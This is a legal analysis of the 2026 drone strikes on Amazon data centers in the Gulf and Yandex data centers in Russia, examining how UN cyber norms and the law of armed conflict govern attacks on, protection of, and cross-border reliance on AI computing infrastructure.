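Armed forces attacked commercial data centers in two wars in 2026. Iran hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March. In October, after Russian attacks on data centers in Ukraine, Ukraine hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Norm (f) does not govern these strikes because it covers only ICT activity, and Iran and Ukraine used drones. The law of armed conflict does govern them, and under that law a data center can be both critical infrastructure and a lawful target.

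### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded with drones and missiles against several neighboring countries. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a March 2026 legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security. The Intercept (2026) dates the attack to three days after the war began, which would be March 3. The drones started fires and cut the power, and water used to put out the fires damaged more equipment. A third Amazon data center, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterward, apparently by a drone strike nearby. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the data center.

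People in the Emirates lost access to banking, food delivery and other apps that ran on Amazon's cloud, and the Emirati sites were still not working normally on March 11. In September, Amazon's cloud business concluded that it could not recover data stored only at two of the damaged facilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had been able to restart in other regions from backups or surviving copies.

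Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Klonowska and Schmitt and UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* both point out that nobody has shown publicly that any armed force was using the three sites. The US military buys cloud services from Amazon, but contractors must keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorizes an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt think that if any military used the Gulf sites, it more likely ran AI there than stored data, because AI that supports fast-moving operations works better close to the fighting.

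Data centers in Tehran also reportedly came under attack during the war, but the details remain unconfirmed. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

### Attacks in Ukraine and on Yandex

Much less detail is available about Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers. YAC News' *Drone strikes hit three Yandex data centres in four days* (2026) reported that Russia had hit the data centers of eight Ukrainian companies, but this figure is unconfirmed. Russia defended its bombing of Ukraine's power grid in February as a legitimate part of its military campaign, according to Newsday (2026).

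Ukraine first struck Yandex overnight on October 7–8, when drones started a fire at a data center in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region (The Moscow Times, *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks*, 2026). Yandex reported no injuries at Sasovo, and network monitors found its connectivity down to about 70 percent of normal that day (Antoniuk, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, 2026). Drones damaged a second site, in the Kaluga region, on the morning of October 9. A third, in Vladimir, stopped working after a strike on October 11 (Xinhua, *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks*, 2026). Antoniuk counted five Yandex data centers in Russia, while most other accounts say six.

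Yandex runs a search engine, email, taxis, deliveries, maps and payments, and rents computing power to other companies. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes outages in most of these services. News websites, an airport in St. Petersburg, a fast-food chain and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar also had problems. Some customers found their money frozen in Yandex Pay. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar trouble.

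The recovery took weeks, and for some customers it will never be complete:

- By October 19, people could order rides and deliveries again, but Yandex was still restricting its business cloud, according to EconoTimes' *Yandex Says Ride and Delivery Services Are Available Again* (2026).
- On October 29, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that the main functions of every service were back.
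- On November 10, Yandex said it had restored 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The other 2.84 percent was beyond recovery because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).
- By December 2, users could reach 99.99 percent of the files on Yandex Disk, its storage service, as Vedomosti reported.

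The data centers that Ukraine hit also housed three supercomputers on which Yandex trained AI models. The supercomputers' condition was still uncertain on October 12. They use advanced American chips that Russia cannot easily replace, and two of the sites also hosted everyday cloud services, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The same week, Ukraine struck a data center connected with Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The Council describes it as still under construction, while *Data centre warfare* (2026), from the academic research group DIESL, calls it a facility that the bank used.

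Kyiv described the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers. President Zelensky later said there was less hatred on social media because fewer Russian bots were active, a claim others soon disputed.

### Why norm (f) does not govern the strikes

The Iranian and Ukrainian strikes may meet most of the conditions in norm (f), because states carried them out deliberately, they caused physical damage, and the public lost services. But the norm covers only ICT activity. If a drone's reliance on software and radio links made a strike ICT activity, the use of nearly every modern weapon would count too.

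The other two norms on critical infrastructure have the same limit. A country that left its data centers exposed to drones would not fall short of the protection norm, (g). The Emirates could not have used norm (h) to ask other governments for help after the March fires.

### The same damage by cyber means

The law of armed conflict would still have applied if Iranian hackers had instead started the same fires by breaking into the power systems of the two Emirati data centers, because its rules on attacks depend on what an operation does to people and objects, whatever the weapon. In 2021 the UN experts noted that this law applies only in armed conflict, and that states needed to study further how its principles apply to information and communications technology.

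Lawyers disagree more about operations that cause no physical damage. The targeting rules apply to "attacks", roughly meaning operations that can be expected to injure people or damage objects. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, most of the experts treat a loss of function as damage, although some of them do so only if the equipment needs repair or replacement. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* applies this to a wartime campaign of strikes and hacking against Wildberries, a Russian online retailer. The hacking disrupted payments and customer service for some days but left the systems intact, so it was not an attack under any of these readings. A UNIDIR (2026) study of national positions shows that governments also differ over whether digital data is an "object" at all. If it isn't, deleting a hospital's records may not count as damage unless the deletion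 has further effects.

| Wartime operation against a data center | Do the targeting rules apply? | Could norm (f) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Drones burn the servers | Yes | No, because the means are not ICT |
| Malicious code burns the servers | Yes | Yes, if the norm extends to wartime and the attack is unlawful |
| Malicious code disables the servers until technicians repair them | Yes, according to most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts | Yes, on the same two conditions, if services to the public suffer |
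| Malicious code interrupts payments for a few days and leaves the systems intact | No | Only if the norm extends to wartime and the operation breaks some other rule |

The first of those conditions is unsettled, since states disagree about whether norm (f) extends to wartime.

The second condition makes the norm depend on the law of armed conflict. Norm (f) would normally not cover a cyberattack on a data center that complies with the rules on targeting, but an attack that violates those rules may also breach the norm. For example, a legal view from Ukraine's defense ministry, published by the Lieber Institute, concludes that Russia's 2022 hack of the Viasat satellite network violated the ban on indiscriminate attacks. On that analysis, the hack was unlawful even though the war had begun or was about to begin.

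Norm (f) refers to international law in general. The law of armed conflict binds an aggressor and its victim equally, but a state that starts an unlawful war also breaches the UN Charter's ban on force. Read literally, the norm could therefore cover an aggressor's cyberattack on a data center that was a lawful military target, because the whole campaign was contrary to the Charter. It would not cover an identical attack by the defender. The experts did not say whether they intended this.

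In any case, the norm would add little in wartime, because the rules that make some attacks on civilian data centers unlawful are already binding, and breaking them can be a war crime. If a data center hosting a country's hospital systems burned down in such an attack, its government would surely accuse the attacker of breaking those rules before it cited a voluntary norm.

### When a data center is a military objective

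The law of armed conflict divides objects into two groups. A party to a conflict may attack military objectives, and it may not attack civilian objects, which are all the rest. The accepted definition comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds Russia and Ukraine. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined it, but the same rules bind them as customary law. An object is a military objective only if it passes both parts of a test:

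1. It contributes effectively to military action, whether through its nature, its location, its purpose or its use.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it, in whole or in part, offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

"Use" means what the object does now, and "purpose" means what someone intends to do with it later. These are the two criteria that usually matter for a data center. Critical infrastructure status is not a factor in either part of the test. In *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026), Schmitt applies the test to individual targets, not sectors. The attacker therefore has to examine the particular facility, and Ukraine could not justify hitting one Yandex site by showing that soldiers used another.

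#### Storing data

A data center that stores military intelligence contributes to military action, but one that holds only personnel files on civilian officials with no connection to the armed forces does not. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers.

The case is harder when the military has copied its intelligence to several places. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that destroying one copy still offers a definite, though smaller, advantage. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, law professors at West Point, write in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that it might not offer the necessary advantage. Their view seems closer to the treaty, because it is hard to say what definite advantage the attacker has gained if the enemy can open the same file a minute later from another city. Cloud companies routinely keep copies in several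 places, so this disagreement could decide whether many ordinary data centers are lawful targets.

#### Running models for the armed forces

Inference for a military system is the clearest case. If a data center runs a model that picks out targets or plans supply routes for troops in combat, shutting the center down interferes with ongoing operations. Armed forces have begun to depend on this kind of computing. Buzatu notes in *Bombing Clouds* that AI-assisted systems reportedly helped the United States identify and rank about 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the March fighting.

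Even here, the attacker has to know which building is doing the computing. A cloud company can move a model between sites within minutes, so intelligence about its location may be wrong later the same day. If the military can instantly switch to several other data centers, Alcala and Nasu's point about alternatives also applies to computing power.

#### Having once trained a military model

Klonowska and Schmitt write that a data center's past use for training does not make it a military objective. Once a developer has finished and delivered a model, the weights are on other machines, so destroying the building where it was trained does not affect the model. The building is then a civilian object unless it has some present or planned military use.

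Planned military use can make a data center a lawful target again. An armed force may, for example, intend to retrain a model there every few months. Klonowska and Schmitt would require the attacker to be almost certain of the future use. Alcala and Nasu are more permissive. They think a contract for the military use of equipment can be enough evidence of an enemy's intentions, and that specialized computers with exceptional processing power might qualify as targets because of what they could do for the military.

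The disagreement about contracts is smaller than it looks. Klonowska and Schmitt object to treating a company's general relationship with an army as proof of what a particular building is for, while Alcala and Nasu have in mind contracts that cover the equipment itself. For example, Amazon's agreement with the Pentagon does not show what its Bahrain data center was for, but a lease reserving half of that data center for the US Navy would.

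Their disagreement about capability matters far more for AI. Almost every cluster that can train a frontier model has exceptional processing power that some army could use. If capability were enough, a cluster's owner could do nothing to keep it a civilian object once a war began, short of removing the chips. As safeguards, Alcala and Nasu reject any presumption that data centers are targetable and require the commander to judge in good faith that both parts of the test are met. But the first part would exclude very little, so nearly all of the protection would depend on the second, whether the military advantage was definite.

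### Applying the test to the 2026 strikes

An attacker must decide whether an object is a military objective before striking it. Iranian television said that Iran attacked the Amazon data centers to find out what they were for, and an attack for that purpose is unlawful on its face. Klonowska and Schmitt think Iran more likely suspected military use. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must presume that an object is civilian, and the more doubtful the intelligence, the harder the attack is to defend. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful if no military was using the sites or was almost certain to use them. They do not say whether this was the case, because the evidence is not public.

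Retaliation, Kyiv's stated reason, does not legally justify the strikes on the Yandex sites. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, a rule the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) restated in February 2026 in connection with the attacks on power systems, Newsday reported. If the sites were military objectives, Ukraine needed no earlier Russian attack to justify hitting them. Retaliation explains why Ukraine chose data centers in October, but a lawyer defending the strikes would have to show how the Russian military used the sites.

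Other possible justifications for the strikes are weak. According to *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026), Ukraine has been trying to weaken Russia's economy by striking infrastructure that Russia's largest companies depend on. But the Lieber Institute's analysis of the Wildberries campaign stresses that an economic advantage is not a military one. Fewer hostile posts on social media would be a doubtful military advantage even if the figures were right. If the Sberbank site was still under construction, only its planned use could make it a lawful target.

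*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both sides' justifications and finds that the attacks raise four major questions of international law. The pro-Russian outlet ANNA News presented the article as a verdict against Ukraine alone. Maria Koleda's report (2026) stated in its headline that Ukraine was violating international law, but in its opening sentence only that the strikes may conflict with it, because Kyiv had not confirmed any military use of the sites. Russia should likewise explain the military use of each Ukrainian data center it attacked.

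### Civilian servers in a shared building

Suppose an army rents a tenth of a data center to run its targeting software, and hospitals, banks and shops use the rest. The building is a military objective while the army is using it, even though civilians use the other servers. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects from an attack must still not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the hospitals' servers count under these rules.

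The United States and Israel hold that an object that cannot be attacked in parts is a military objective in its entirety, so an attacker may disregard the loss of the civilian servers inside it. The ICRC and many others hold that the attacker must count the loss of any servers it can identify as purely civilian, and must look for ways to spare them. Both positions are given here as Klonowska and Schmitt describe them.

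In the example, nine-tenths of the equipment that a missile destroys would weigh against the attack under the ICRC's view, but not under the American and Israeli view. Under the ICRC's view, the attacker might have to choose a narrower method. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest a cyber operation that cuts off only the military's access, or a strike on only the part of the building that holds the military's servers.

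The two views differ less on harm outside the data center. Under both, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths, injuries and physical damage caused by the loss of services. If patients would probably die because hospitals lost their software, that weighs against the strike. Mere inconvenience does not count under either view, and experts have not settled whether a loss of function without physical consequences ever counts.

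The Yandex outages had effects of each kind. Failed taxi bookings in Kazakhstan were an inconvenience. A failed glucose monitor could lead to an injury, though no report establishes that it did. Frozen money falls between the two. One customer complained of having no money for food, but Klonowska and Schmitt would count a loss of banking access only if it led to something like severe hunger. A planner in Kyiv would also have had to foresee these effects, but outsiders can seldom find out which services a data center hosts.

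On this point, the law of armed conflict and norm (f) can conflict. Under the ICRC's view, an attacker may have to use a cyber operation instead of a bomb if doing so would spare the hospitals' servers, but norm (f) discourages only the cyber operation. The conflict is limited, because a cyber operation that disabled only military access would not impair a service to the public. But if the operation went wrong and took the hospitals offline, the attacker could face criticism under norm (f) that it would not have faced for bombing the building.

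### Whether critical status protects a data center

Critical infrastructure status does not make a data center immune from attack. The law of war gives special protection to some kinds of object, including hospitals, but not to data centers, and no government can create such protection by adding a building to a national list. The law does forbid attacks on a data center that serves only civilians, whether or not the center is listed.

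A public listing could still help a little. If Britain announced that a certain class of data centers runs its hospitals, an attacker would find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the deaths of patients, and it might have more reason to doubt that a site was military. But a listing can also be used against the state that made it. If a government classified its training clusters as critical because they are vital to national defense, its enemy would certainly cite the classification as evidence of military use, though it would not be proof.

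In peacetime, military use does not remove a data center's claim to protection under norm (f), which has no exception for military objectives, a category that exists only in armed conflict. If a rival state's hackers shut down the whole shared building in peacetime, they would disrupt the hospitals' services to the public just as they would if the army were not there. The norm would protect the army's tenth of the building only against damage, if at all, because the software there provides no service to the public.

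Military customers do weaken the claim in practice. Other governments may have less sympathy for a victim whose data center was running another army's targeting software. The host state can also be drawn into a war it didn't choose. Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain was at war with Iran on February 27, 2026. Iran's bombardment the next day started an armed conflict with both, and from then on a military contract signed in peacetime could be used as evidence that a building was a target. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) discusses states' duty to separate military from civilian computing where feasible, and this risk is one reason for that duty.

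A state can also exploit the change from peace to war. Suppose its hackers hide malicious code in a foreign data center in peacetime and leave it inactive. The code does not damage or impair anything, so norm (f) does not cover it, even if the intrusion is unlawful. If the hackers activate it on the first day of a war, the military objective test applies, and the army's rented servers may make the whole building a lawful target.

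## The duty to protect AI computing, including computing that serves other countries

Norm (g), on protecting one's own critical infrastructure, applies to malicious code that a foreign state has hidden in a data center but not activated, although norm (f) does not. Norm (g) applies because a government can find and remove the code before a crisis. The government doesn't need to know who planted the code or whether planting it broke international law, so norm (g) also covers threats from criminals and AI agents released by accident, as well as from foreign intelligence services.

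### What norm (g) asks of a state

Paragraphs 47 to 50 of the UN General Assembly's 2021 expert report explain norm (g). The report first reaffirms all states' commitment to protect critical infrastructure "under their jurisdiction". Paragraph 48 lets each state choose its measures, just as paragraph 44 lets it decide which infrastructure is critical. The measures can be structural, technical, organizational, legislative or regulatory, and they include whatever is needed to "restore functionality" after an incident. A state can therefore meet part of the norm by speeding up recovery, even if it can't keep every intruder out. Paragraph 50 adds that it would help to promote the security of ICT products throughout their lifecycle and to classify incidents by scale and seriousness.

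Under norm (g), states should take into account resolution 58/199, the UN General Assembly's *Creation of a global culture of cybersecurity* (2004), which gives more detail. The Assembly adopted it in December 2003 and recognized in it that each country would determine its own critical information infrastructures, so the principle of national choice is more than a decade older than the norms. An annex lists eleven elements of protection, but the Assembly only "takes note" of them and "invites" governments to consider them. A state could therefore adopt few of the eleven and still say that it had considered them all.

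The annex does not mention data centers, but most of it is easy to apply to them. The table gives a possible measure for six of the elements.

| Element in the 2003 annex | A measure for an AI data center |
|---|---|
| Identify interdependencies | Record which hospitals, banks and ministries rely on each hall, and which substation, water supply and login service the hall relies on |
| Run emergency warning networks | Warn every operator that uses a particular cooling controller when someone finds a flaw in it |
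| Share information between public and private bodies | Report intrusions to the government, including near misses |
| Keep crisis communications working | Give officials and engineers a channel that does not run on the cloud they are trying to repair |
| Trace attacks and, where appropriate, inform other states | Keep a record of every remote command to the power and cooling systems |
| Train staff and test contingency plans | Rehearse moving the hospitals' models to another site |

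#### Power and cooling

Servers overheat within minutes of losing their cooling, so an operator has little time to find the cause. The operator can keep building controls on a network separate from its office network and the internet, require a second person to approve remote changes, and make sure staff can run the pumps and chillers by hand. The same precautions suit the switches and backup generators that supply electricity.

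In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, former officials, lawyers and people in the industry say that companies should rehearse worst-case scenarios and perhaps bring security closer to that of nuclear plants. That level of security would be excessive for most sites, because a reactor is dangerous in itself, while the danger from a failed data center depends on who was relying on it. A site that helps dispatch ambulances might justify the expense.

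#### Incident reports

Reporting deadlines are short, such as the 24 hours in Britain's bill, because a report is most useful while an attack is still going on. One operator may see only a faulty pump, but a government that receives the same report from three operators in a morning can warn the rest. If a government follows paragraph 50 and grades incidents by seriousness, it should probably count the services that failed rather than the megawatts or minutes lost. It would also have to ask operators of training clusters to report tampering with data or model weights.

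#### Backup capacity

Storing a spare copy of a model's weights is cheap, but keeping a hall of advanced chips idle for emergencies is expensive. The cheapest reserve may be a training cluster whose owner agrees to pause training in an emergency and run the model for the hospitals. The owner and the hospitals would have to arrange this in advance, copy the weights to the cluster, settle whether patient data may be sent there, and test the switchover. This role would also strengthen the cluster's claim to be critical infrastructure.

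### What "appropriate" leaves open

The experts set no minimum for protection. They acknowledged elsewhere in their report that states differ in their capacity to secure information systems, so "appropriate" presumably means less from a small country with few security specialists than from the United States. That is fair, but it lets a government defend almost any level of effort. A state would most clearly fail this duty if it designated a data center as critical, learned of a serious flaw with a cheap fix, and did nothing.

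The experts also did not say who should pay. They addressed the norm to states, though private companies own much of the world's AI computing. A company has good reason to spend money on preventing its own losses, but less reason to prevent those of a hospital that relies on its computing through another company. A government can require more protection, in which case customers will probably pay more, or subsidize it, in which case taxpayers pay to protect some of the richest companies in the world. In resolution 58/199, the Assembly called for transferring technology to developing countries and helping them build capacity, but it created no fund.

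Norm (g) covers only ICT threats, so it leaves out heatwaves, drones and ordinary fires, which can do just as much damage. A fire at a government data center in South Korea disrupted digital services and destroyed a significant amount of data, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026). In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) urge governments to disperse data centers geographically and not to rely on cybersecurity alone. This is sensible because a second site a few hundred kilometers away helps against both malicious code and missiles. But a government could still claim to have met norm (g) if it kept all its computing in one place with excellent network security.

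### A data center whose users are abroad

Few countries can build all the AI computing they will want. The Tony Blair Institute expects many governments to rely on external providers, especially for training frontier models. Some of that computing is going to the Gulf. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, describes multi-gigawatt projects in Saudi Arabia and Oman. A single 2-gigawatt campus would match Britain's total data center capacity in 2026. Oman has only about five million people, so a campus of that size there would probably do much of its computing for users abroad.

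Suppose an American company owns a data center campus in Oman and runs models there that hospitals in Kenya use to read scans. A foreign intelligence service shuts off the cooling, and the Kenyan hospitals lose access to the models for two days. Oman has never designated the campus as critical infrastructure, but Kenya considers it vital.

#### Whose designation counts

Paragraph 44 lets each state designate as critical only infrastructure "within its jurisdiction", but under international law a state's jurisdiction can extend beyond its territory. The United States has legal power over American companies abroad, and its use of that power affected foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It could therefore argue that the campus is within American jurisdiction too.

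Territory is still the most natural meaning. The experts wrote in paragraph 47 of protecting infrastructure under a state's jurisdiction, and only Oman can send inspectors or police into the building. If the United States could designate the campus alone, it would in effect decide what Oman had to protect. On this reading, Kenya cannot designate the campus either, no matter how many Kenyan patients depend on it.

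Kenya can designate its own hospitals as critical infrastructure, though, and that may be enough, because norm (f) does not require the attacked computers to be in the same country as the public that loses a service. Shutting off the cooling in Oman impairs hospitals in Kenya. Paragraph 46 supports this argument, because an intelligence service that followed it would have to consider Kenyan patients wherever the servers are.

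The argument has two weaknesses. First, the attacker might not have known about the Kenyan hospitals, and it is unclear whether an impairment must be intentional. Kenya's case would be stronger if it had said publicly that its health service depended on computing in Oman. Second, the shutdown might violate Oman's sovereignty without violating Kenya's. Kenya could still cite norm (f), which refers to the attacker's obligations without specifying which state they are owed to, but Oman might be the only one of the two with a right to take countermeasures.

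#### What the host owes to foreign users

The experts came closest to addressing this situation in paragraph 49, where they observed that some states host infrastructure that provides services regionally or internationally, and that ICT threats to it could be destabilizing. They said states "in such arrangements" could encourage cross-border cooperation with the owners and operators to improve security and to detect and mitigate incidents. The phrase plausibly includes Kenya as well as Oman, which gives Kenya a reason to ask to join the security planning. But "could encourage" is very weak, even for a voluntary norm. The experts also did not say whose designation counts, or whether the host must protect a site that serves foreigners as carefully as one that serves its own citizens.

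Oman would pay for the inspectors, though much of the benefit would go to Kenya. A host country has some reason to spend the money, since companies may build their next campus elsewhere if the country gains a reputation for poor security. A shortage would be a harder problem because, as the Modern War Institute points out, these sites rely on local power and water. If an attack on the grid left Oman without enough electricity, its government might well supply homes before the computers that serve hospitals in Nairobi. Norm (g) would not prevent that, although Kenya would have a serious complaint if Oman had promised otherwise.

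### Digital embassies

The two governments could settle most of this in advance by treaty. In a digital embassy, a state keeps data or computing in another country, but its own law still governs them. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) traces the idea to Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep government data and essential registries there. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

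The Tony Blair Institute calls the Estonian arrangement a "data embassy" because its main purpose is to preserve and recover records. The institute uses "digital embassy" for a wider range of arrangements, which can include running live services or AI models abroad. The difference would matter to the Kenyan hospitals, because they would need a running model, not just a backup of their records, to read scans.

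Existing diplomatic law does not cover these facilities, so the host and the guest have to agree on protections themselves. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to interpret their arrangement "in the spirit of the Vienna Convention", the treaty that makes ordinary embassies inviolable. As the institute describes the model, the host guarantees non-interference, security and continuous access, while the guest keeps authority over its data and systems.

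Two Gulf states have taken a different route, through their own legislation. Bahrain passed a law under which foreign law can apply to designated cloud environments. Saudi Arabia has drafted a Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub:

- a private hub, a dedicated site that operates exclusively under the guest country's law
- an extended hub, where an operator or its users may run their work under that law
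- a virtual hub, a shared environment in which foreign work remains under a foreign state's legal authority

The virtual hub most resembles ordinary commercial AI, because a hospital's requests would run on the same machines as everyone else's. It may also be the hardest to secure and the hardest to describe to an outsider as one country's infrastructure.

A treaty could state that both governments regard the computing as critical infrastructure, and specify the host's security measures and who announces an attack. The World Economic Forum has published a framework for such agreements, which covers political commitment, legal scope, data, technical safeguards and operating rules. It has no heading for status under the UN norms, so negotiators would have to add one. Several of its suggestions would help with norm (g), including drills in which the work moves to another site and tested plans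 for leaving a provider. It also suggests time-limited protections against surges in the host's own demand. Kenya would need such protections if its hospitals and Oman's needed the same chips at the same time.

A treaty of this kind binds only the states that sign it, and the government whose intelligence service attacks the campus has promised nothing to Oman or Kenya. Publishing the agreement would still make it difficult for that government to claim it hadn't known what the campus was for.

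Inviolability can also make computing harder to protect. If Omani inspectors may not enter Kenya's hall, they can't check its computers for hidden code. The two states would have to divide the work, with Kenya securing the machines and software while Oman protected the electricity, cooling and cables outside. An agreement about government systems might leave out a private hospital that buys access to a model from a company, even though much cross-border AI reaches the public through such purchases.

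These agreements are much easier to make before a crisis. Ukraine moved government data and services out of danger early in the Russian invasion, but according to the Tony Blair Institute, it relied heavily on emergency partnerships with technology companies because it had few arrangements already in place.

### Asking for help under norm (h)

Suppose the attackers send their commands to the Omani campus through rented servers in Brazil. Under norm (h), Oman can ask Brazil to stop the activity coming from Brazilian territory. It can also ask any other state for assistance, most obviously the United States, where the company's engineers are. Oman does not have to formally designate the campus before asking, unless Brazil insists that only listed infrastructure counts.

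Kenya's position is slightly weaker because the norm asks states to mitigate activity "aimed at" another state's critical infrastructure, and the attackers aimed at a building in Oman. A Brazilian official could reply that nobody had aimed at Kenyan hospitals, even though the hospitals were suffering the effects. A joint request from Oman and Kenya would avoid this objection, and the two countries could commit to making one in a digital embassy treaty.

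Kenya may also want things that only the host can provide, such as a promise to restart the hospitals' models ahead of training runs. The guidance is broad enough to include this, since paragraph 52 extends to any help that is "reasonably available and practicable". Under the same wording, Kenya could ask a third country for spare computing, which might be the most useful help. A country whose chips are in use could fairly refuse.

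The main difficulty is speed. Paragraph 53 says that a state asking for help benefits from knowing whom to contact, and that the state receiving the request should decide promptly and openly whether it can help. Paragraph 54 recommends common templates, including a reply that acknowledges the request and gives the timing, scope and terms of any help. Without known contacts and templates, a two-day outage could end before Kenya's foreign ministry found the right office in Brasília. The experts also allowed states to turn to the private sector, and the company that rents out the Brazilian servers could probably disconnect them faster than any government.

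Brazil has its own reason to answer, since Oman may suspect Brazil of involvement until it does. In paragraph 55, the experts noted that an offer of help from the state where the activity originates can prevent misperceptions and reduce the risk of escalation.

### The defender's duty in war

In an armed conflict, a binding duty applies alongside the voluntary norm. *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017) explains Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that also defines military objectives. "To the maximum extent feasible", each party must move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. According to the article, lawyers have written far less about these defender's duties than about the attacker's. McKenzie and Massingham apply the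 defender's duties to the design of digital infrastructure, and UNIDIR applies them to data centers.

Article 58 is broader than norm (g) in most respects. It covers every danger from military operations, including drone attacks, and it protects civilian objects whether or not a government considers them critical. Its "feasible" standard is about as flexible as the "appropriate" standard in norm (g), but a party that ignores feasible precautions breaks the law.

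#### Decisions before the war

Nobody can move a data center once an attack has begun. A central argument in Klonowska and Schmitt's October 2026 article is that peacetime decisions about where data centers stand and how states protect them may determine the risks to civilians when a conflict starts.

It is less clear that the law requires such decisions in peacetime, because Article 58 is addressed to the parties to a conflict. In a 2026 post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Grigaitė argues that the principle of precaution can require measures before any fighting starts. She concedes that the law does not directly regulate urban planning and sets no fixed distance between military objectives and civilians. Her argument is strongest on practical grounds, since few precautions will still be feasible if a government waits for war.

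Grigaitė's example is a military training area that Lithuania is planning near the Polish and Belarusian borders. The armed forces compared seven sites and chose one that reportedly contained twelve residential buildings and one commercial building. The official explanation seems to have covered only the people inside the boundary. It did not describe the surrounding population or any nearby power, water or medical facilities. A government could easily make the same mistake with a military data center by choosing an empty stretch of desert and overlooking the hospitals that would use the other half of the servers.

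#### Separating military from civilian computing

Military and civilian computing are sometimes already separate. The Pentagon does not want its classified data mixed with civilian technology, and The Intercept describes cloud regions that companies reserve for the US military. Each region consists of separate physical data centers, so an attacker who knows the locations can tell a military building from a civilian one.

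Separation by software is much less useful in a war. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026) points out that software may keep military and civilian data apart while both sit on the same hardware. The software may stop a hacker from moving between them, but a missile that hits the hardware destroys both. Putting military machines in their own hall is better, provided the halls don't share a cooling plant. The Lieber Institute's analysis treats support systems as separate components, each of which may become a military objective through its use. If one plant cools both halls, an enemy could lawfully attack it and also shut down civilian servers, such as those used by hospitals. Separate buildings with separate power and cooling would give civilians the most protection.

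Separating military from civilian computing is expensive, because cloud companies save money by letting customers share machines. It also shows an enemy which building the army uses. A government may be reluctant to reveal that, but hiding military computing among hospital servers puts the hospitals at risk, which is the danger Article 58 is meant to reduce.

Companies would have to do some of the work. An article co-published by Just Security and Tech Policy Press says companies may need to segment military and civilian uses where feasible, and should be as open as possible with civilian customers about the risks. SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights group, wants a firewall between the two uses. It also argues that data centers should not be lawful targets at all, which would require a change in the law.

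These duties leave a gap when a data center hosts data for a foreign army. Israeli military data was reportedly stored on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, according to a March 2026 analysis in Just Security. Article 58 concerns civilians and civilian objects under a party's control, and Israel does not control the data center's Dutch customers. The Netherlands controls the territory but was not a party to Israel's wars. If the Dutch government wanted military and civilian data kept in separate buildings, it would have to require this under its own law, in peacetime.
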